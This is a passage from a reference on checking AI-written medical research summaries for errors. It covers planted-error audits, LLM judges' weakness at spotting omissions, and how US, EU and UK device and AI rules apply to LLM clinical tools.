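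Planting errors in a draft is better supported as a way to measure checking than as a way to improve it, since none of these studies tested whether it makes people more alert. A colleague adds 20 known errors to a draft, such as "reduced" for "was associated with", and counts how many the checker finds. If the checker finds 14 of the planted errors and 7 real ones, the catch rate is about 70%, so the draft probably had 10 real errors and 3 remain. With only 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. The estimate also fails if the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones. The colleague must keep a list of the planted errors and remove them all afterwards.

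The evidence for forced comparison, such as checking a study's PICO field by field, comes from tests of software. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested LLM judges on AI-written notes of medical consultations, using 500 pairs of notes that differed by one error. When the error was an addition or alteration, the judges scored the flawed note below the clean one 79–94% of the time, depending on the judge's design. When it was an omission, they did so only 50–63% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

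Rewording the prompt didn't make the judges useful for finding omissions. Having the LLM list the facts from the consultation and check them one by one helped, but the more sensitive of two versions still flagged only 37% of the notes with omissions, along with 6% of the clean ones. Fox and colleagues cite another study in which physicians noticed planted omissions about as often as other errors, so the list may be less necessary for people than for software.

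The last remedy is to focus on causal verbs and patient populations. Suppose 50 of the draft's 200 claims describe a treatment's effect, and those 50 contain 8 of the 10 errors. A checker who compared each of the 50 with its paper and caught 90% of the errors would find about 7, as many as a full reading finds, while checking only a quarter of the claims. The 2 errors elsewhere would remain. No experiment here tested this approach, and its value depends on errors being concentrated in the claims that are checked. Checking a small random sample of the other 150 would show whether they are.

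Of the four, forced comparison has the most direct evidence for finding missing information, although no trial has tested it with human checkers of research summaries. It also combines easily with the targeted approach, since a checker can list the study design and the patients for the 50 claims that matter most.

### When the tool is better than the checker

Some researchers doubt that human checks help at all once a tool outperforms people. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI alone scored 87% (90% in the abstract), slightly but not significantly above both groups of physicians who used it. Wu and colleagues found that physicians with access to GPT-5.4 scored below many AI systems working alone.

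A checker can make a good draft worse by "correcting" claims that were right. Suppose a draft has 190 sound claims and 10 errors, and a checker fixes 7 of the errors but wrongly changes 10 of the sound claims. The draft then has 13 errors instead of 10. The checker improves the draft only if they wrongly change fewer than 7 sound claims, or under 4% of them. Requiring a quotation from the source for every correction should reduce this risk, because a checker relying on memory or instinct will often fail to find one that supports the change.

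People using an accurate AI tool can do better than the tool alone. In the eye surgery study, the AI alone answered 92.6% of the hardest items correctly, and people using it answered 95.6% correctly. Wu and colleagues calculated that if physicians had adopted every suggestion GPT-5.4 made to them, their plans would have scored higher than both their original plans and the AI's. A second opinion is useful here because the physicians and the AI made different mistakes.

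Meta-pipe stops for human decisions at five points, although otto-SR's results suggest that full automation can beat people on individual tasks. Lin and Yeh defend these stops by arguing that human checks help build trust when a review asks a new question and there is no earlier review to compare it with. They don't claim that the checks improve quality, and say that only a validation study can show whether human oversight makes the results more or less accurate.

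Their reply is a good reason to keep people involved in new reviews, where nobody yet knows the tool's error rate, but a weaker reason to have them reread everything after the tool has passed a test in that review. Li and colleagues propose matching the level of automation to the type of data and the risk of error. A team following this approach might let a well-tested tool fill in publication dates unchecked, but have a person confirm every study's design and patient population.

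## What medical regulators require

Medical regulators also count on people to catch an AI tool's errors. In the United States, software for clinicians can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if its users can check the basis of its advice. An AI tool that counts as a device has to meet safety and performance standards, and its maker often needs outside approval before selling it. If the tool isn't a device, the device regulator has little authority over it.

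Whether a tool counts as a medical device usually depends on the maker's intended purpose, so the same LLM could be a device in one product and not in another. The table applies the three regimes to four tools. Most entries are marked "probably" because the answer depends on the details of the product and how the maker describes it.

| Tool | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
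| Finds papers for a review team | Not a device | Not a device | Not a device |
| Summarises studies for clinicians, with no particular patient in mind | Probably not a device | Probably not a device | Probably not a device |
| Answers a clinician's question about a named patient | A device unless it meets all four legal criteria | Probably a device | Probably a device if it interprets the patient's data |
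| Advises patients about their own treatment | A device, though the rules may go unenforced if the risk is low | Probably a device | Probably a device |

### The four US criteria

Congress exempted some decision support software from device law in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. To qualify, software must meet all four of these criteria:

1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
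2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records, peer-reviewed studies or guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, and so not to rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

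*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and devices, interprets the criteria. The FDA issued this guidance on 6 January and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. The guidance isn't binding, so a company can take another approach that satisfies the law.

A tool that handles only text will usually meet the first criterion. A tool that also analyses a photo of a patient's rash would not, even if the photo was taken on a phone, because the FDA counts any image that software analyses for a medical purpose as a medical image. A tool can use a clinician's written report of a heart tracing, but not the tracing itself.

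### Accepted sources

For the second criterion, the FDA expects information from "well-understood and accepted sources", such as peer-reviewed papers, clinical guidelines, textbooks and material from government agencies. The FDA's examples do not include preprints, though the list is not exhaustive.

Tools that search or summarise the literature fall well within the FDA's exemption for some decision support software. The agency's examples of software that can be exempt include a tool that matches a patient's details to peer-reviewed papers on related topics and one that supplies reference information about a disease. Software that only displays or prints medical information doesn't count as decision support.

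The invented cohort study of drug X would probably be an accepted source if it appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, even though confounding could explain its whole result. The FDA also says that studies and similar information should not omit anything material, but this applies only to what the tool reads. A tool could summarize a complete paper without mentioning that all the participants were women with diabetes and still meet the second criterion.

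### Single recommendations

Under the third criterion, a tool may give a clinician a list of options, even in order of preference, but not a specific instruction. If a clinician asks how to prevent a heart attack in a 58-year-old woman with diabetes, the tool may answer "Options include a statin, blood pressure treatment and drug X" but not "Start drug X".

The 2026 guidance relaxes this rule. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements. One of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. Such software is still legally a device, so the FDA could change its policy without a new law.

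The relaxed policy depends on someone judging correctly that only one option is appropriate. An AI tool that overstates the evidence for drug X could make the drug look like the only reasonable choice when it isn't. Listing options instead of giving an instruction doesn't solve this problem, because "options include drug X, which cuts heart attacks by a third" presents an association as cause and effect, just as a direct order to prescribe the drug would.

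### Whether a cited summary meets the review criterion

The fourth criterion matters most for LLMs. At a March 2026 town hall, recorded in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an FDA official said that an LLM-based function "may meet this criterion" if it sufficiently enables a professional to review the basis for its recommendations.

Two of the FDA's examples, transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), show what this could involve. Each describes a tool that searches a database of clinical studies and ranks approved treatments for a patient. The first tool, for cancer, meets the criterion. It explains how it selected the studies, identifies their full reports, and summarises the strength of each study, including the number of patients, the outcomes, the comparison group and whether patients were randomised. It also points out which studies best match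 the patient and gives the drugs' warnings.

The second tool, for depression, doesn't provide the full study reports, identify the studies that best match the patient, or give the warnings. The FDA therefore classes it as a device, even though it is for trained professionals who have time to read.

The next table applies the same points to an answer about drug X for a 75-year-old woman with diabetes.

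| What the clinician needs | "Drug X cuts heart attacks by a third", with a link | An answer that the clinician could review |
|---|---|---|
| The full study | Perhaps only the abstract | A link to the full paper |
| How the tool chose its evidence | Missing | The search found one relevant study |
| The strength of the study | Missing | A cohort study of 10,000 women, with no random assignment |
| How well it matches the patient | Missing | All participants were aged 50 to 65, so none was as old as this patient |
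| Warnings and missing information | Missing | A risk of serious bleeding, and no recent kidney test in the record |

The bare sentence with a citation looks much more like the depression tool than the cancer tool, so it probably fails. The fuller answer has a good chance of passing. It would give a clinician the facts needed to notice both the causal upgrade and the scope inflation, although neither error appears in the FDA's examples.

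The maker of an LLM tool would still have to explain other things about it. The FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the software was developed and tested, including any groups of patients in whom its performance is untested or varies widely. In another of its examples, a tool for planning follow-up after a mammogram fails partly because clinicians can't see the key variables behind its advice or enough about the data used to develop and test it. An LLM tool could fail for the same reason if its maker keeps such details secret. Linking to papers may not be enough either, because an LLM can also draw on what it learned in training, which citations don't show.

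### Time pressure and automation bias

The FDA doesn't think software for urgent decisions can meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. It also cites automation bias, which may lead people to follow bad advice or fail to act because the software didn't prompt them. Experiments with physicians support this concern, though they also show that people accept wrong answers even when they have time to look at the citations.

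A general question-answering tool is hard to classify under this rule because clinicians could use it to choose either a long-term blood pressure drug or an emergency stroke treatment. The first use might be exempt, but the second almost certainly wouldn't be. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision is "time-critical".

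The criterion also concerns what the software enables clinicians to do, which may differ from what they actually do. The FDA suggests that some makers may need to test this with users, but at the town hall it had no specific test to recommend. A company can decide for itself that its product is exempt, though it may ask the FDA for an opinion. The FDA may ask for evidence if it has doubts.

### Tools for patients, and tools that are devices

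The US exemption covers only software that gives recommendations to health care professionals, including doctors, nurses and pharmacists. Software that advises patients or their carers is a device, however well it explains its recommendations. The FDA may still choose not to enforce the rules for some low-risk products under its other policies.

Few LLM products have gone through the device process. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the FDA cleared one, UpDoc, in December 2025. It describes UpDoc as a narrow conversational tool that contains a fixed protocol and works under a clinician's supervision. But MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. The two sources may be using different definitions, or UpDoc may have been cleared but not on sale.

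### EU device law

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent of the fourth US criterion, so a tool isn't exempt just because a clinician can check its sources. Under the EU's guidance on software, the main questions are whether the tool has a medical purpose, whether it does more than store, transmit or simply search for information, and whether it is meant to benefit individual patients.

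A tool that finds papers for a review team isn't meant to help a particular patient, so it falls outside the regulation. The same is probably true of one that summarises studies of drug X for any interested clinician. If a clinician can enter a patient's age, illnesses and test results and get advice on whether to prescribe drug X, the tool is probably a device. A tool that gives such advice directly to the patient probably is too.

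The regulation sorts devices into classes by risk. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It moves up to IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. From class IIa upwards, an independent organisation that assesses devices, called a notified body, must be involved before the product goes on sale. Most other software is in class I, and its makers can usually declare for themselves that it meets the rules.

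### The AI Act and its new dates

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. AI software that is a medical device is high-risk if device law requires a notified body to assess it. A class IIa tool that gives patient-specific advice would therefore be high-risk, while a literature search tool would not. The Act also lists some uses that are high-risk in their own right, including emergency patient triage, which could cover a tool that rates how urgently patients need care.

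Makers of high-risk systems must meet requirements on data, accuracy, documentation and human oversight. The Act requires them to design each system so that the people overseeing it can stay aware of automation bias.

These duties don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The table combines the original dates with the new ones from *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

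| Duty | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated text, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk rules for the listed stand-alone uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for products under other EU laws, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The duty to mark AI-generated text can apply to a summarising tool even if the tool is not a medical device. The mark must be machine-readable, and it shows only that AI produced the text, not whether the text is accurate.

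The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", according to the European Parliament. The change matters for AI built into a larger product, such as a scanner, but should make little difference to a chatbot that is itself the medical device, because the Act covers that case separately.

Makers of medical devices had also complained about having to comply with two overlapping laws. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced* described the deal reached in May as only a "partial compromise" on this point. The delay gives device makers more time to comply with the AI Act but doesn't suspend the Medical Device Regulation, which already applies.

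### The UK's current position

The UK's regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), enforces device regulations from 2002 in Great Britain. These follow older EU law, while Northern Ireland applies the EU's current device rules. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply in Great Britain, but British companies must follow it when they sell in the EU.

Under the MHRA's guidance on software, whether a product is a medical device depends on what it does with information. A tool that only gives clinicians information to combine with their own knowledge may not be a device. It may become one if it makes a calculation, or if it interprets data that the clinician doesn't review. Tools for literature searches and general summaries are therefore less likely to be devices than most tools that give patient-specific advice. A tool that summarizes one patient's records is harder to classify,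 because a clinician who reads only the summary hasn't reviewed the data behind it.

These rules may change. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which advises the government, asked for evidence between December 2025 and February 2026. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73% of the 761 respondents didn't think the current framework was sufficient. People who respond to such a call may be more dissatisfied than others, and they may not have all wanted the same changes.

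The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, it concluded that regulators had designed the present approach largely for products that change little and can be assessed at a single point in time. The RCR (2026), the professional body for radiologists, says the proposals include continuous monitoring in real use and faster access to safe and effective AI. The proposals are not yet law, so the existing device rules still apply. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) says a separate response from across government will follow.

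### OpenEvidence's withdrawal

OpenEvidence stopped serving the EU and the UK in April 2026. Telecare Aware's *OpenEvidence app access terminated in the UK and EU* dates the first report to 28 April. In its notice, which the Spanish-language page *OpenEvidence* reproduces, the company blamed "mounting regulatory uncertainty regarding the treatment of AI systems" and named the AI Act among other rules.

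That is the company's reason for leaving, not a legal requirement to leave. The notice didn't cite an order from any regulator. In April, the AI Act's high-risk duties for medical devices were still more than a year away, and EU lawmakers were already discussing a delay. The Act doesn't ban medical chatbots, and it doesn't apply in Great Britain, though Telecare Aware suggests UK guidance had been developing along similar lines.

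Device law was a more immediate issue. If OpenEvidence offered its product in the EU for decisions about individual patients, it probably needed a notified body's certificate whatever happened to the AI Act. If it offered only literature searches and general summaries, it may not have needed one. A tool that answers almost any question is hard to restrict to general uses, so it was unclear whether the product needed a certificate. The company withdrew rather than seek certification or offer a more limited product, and it hasn't explained publicly how it weighed those options.

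### No regulator tests for the two errors

None of the three regimes specifically requires anyone to test AI summaries for causal upgrade or scope inflation, though their general rules could catch some cases. Under EU and UK device law, makers need evidence that a product performs as intended, and an assessor could ask how faithfully the product reports studies. From August 2028, the AI Act will require makers of high-risk devices to describe, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of people. Such a description is different from a check on whether the system has applied a study's result to the wrong group.

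In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on testing generative AI devices. According to Innolitics, it proposes ten elements for these tests. One treats false confidence about contested or outdated information as a safety failure. Another covers clinical knowledge, including contraindications and special populations, and a third covers performance in different subgroups. A tester could include both errors under these headings, but none of the ten is specifically about them.

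*Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* also proposes judging risk by how independently a tool acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. A tool for patients might rank higher because patients can't easily check what it tells them. Adding "talk to your doctor" wouldn't make an instruction less directive. But the FDA stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change of policy. Comments closed on 19 October. Even if the FDA adopts these tests, they would apply only to devices, so an exempt summarising tool might not be covered.

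### Lighter or stricter rules

One argument for lighter rules is that strict ones could leave patients worse off by driving out specialised clinical tools. European clinicians can no longer use OpenEvidence, and some will presumably turn to general chatbots instead. In Wu and colleagues' tests, specialised tools made fewer severe errors than general models.

Companies such as OpenEvidence keep releasing new models, and a trial of one version may provide little evidence about the next. Innolitics argues that studies before launch measure performance at only one point in time and can bankrupt a company before it sells anything, while monitoring after launch can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics has an interest in the outcome because it sells regulatory and engineering services to device makers, but the FDA is also asking whether it should accept more uncertainty before launch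 in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

Monitoring works less well for the two errors discussed in this reference. Suppose drug X does nothing to prevent heart attacks, but doctors prescribe it because of an AI tool's answer. Some of their patients will have heart attacks, but some patients on an effective drug would too, so no single case would look like a software failure. Monitoring would catch the problem only if someone regularly compared the tool's answers with the studies they cite.

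Supporters of lighter rules also point out that doctors have always read textbooks and journals that no device regulator approved, and that they are trained to judge whether a finding fits a patient. But editors review a textbook before it is published, whereas an AI tool writes a new answer each time, and the first person to see it may be a clinician asking about a field outside their own specialty.

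That is the best argument for stricter rules on tools that advise about individual patients. It is weaker for tools that help a review team find papers, because the team can test the tool and check its output before any patient is affected. Requiring approval for every summarising tool would be expensive, and it wouldn't prevent summaries from overstating causation or how widely a finding applies unless approval included tests for those errors. A narrower rule could require any tool that makes a claim about a treatment to show the study's design and participants beside the claim. The FDA's cancer example comes close to this, but only as a recommended way to qualify for an exemption. Nobody has yet shown that displaying those details makes clinicians catch more errors.
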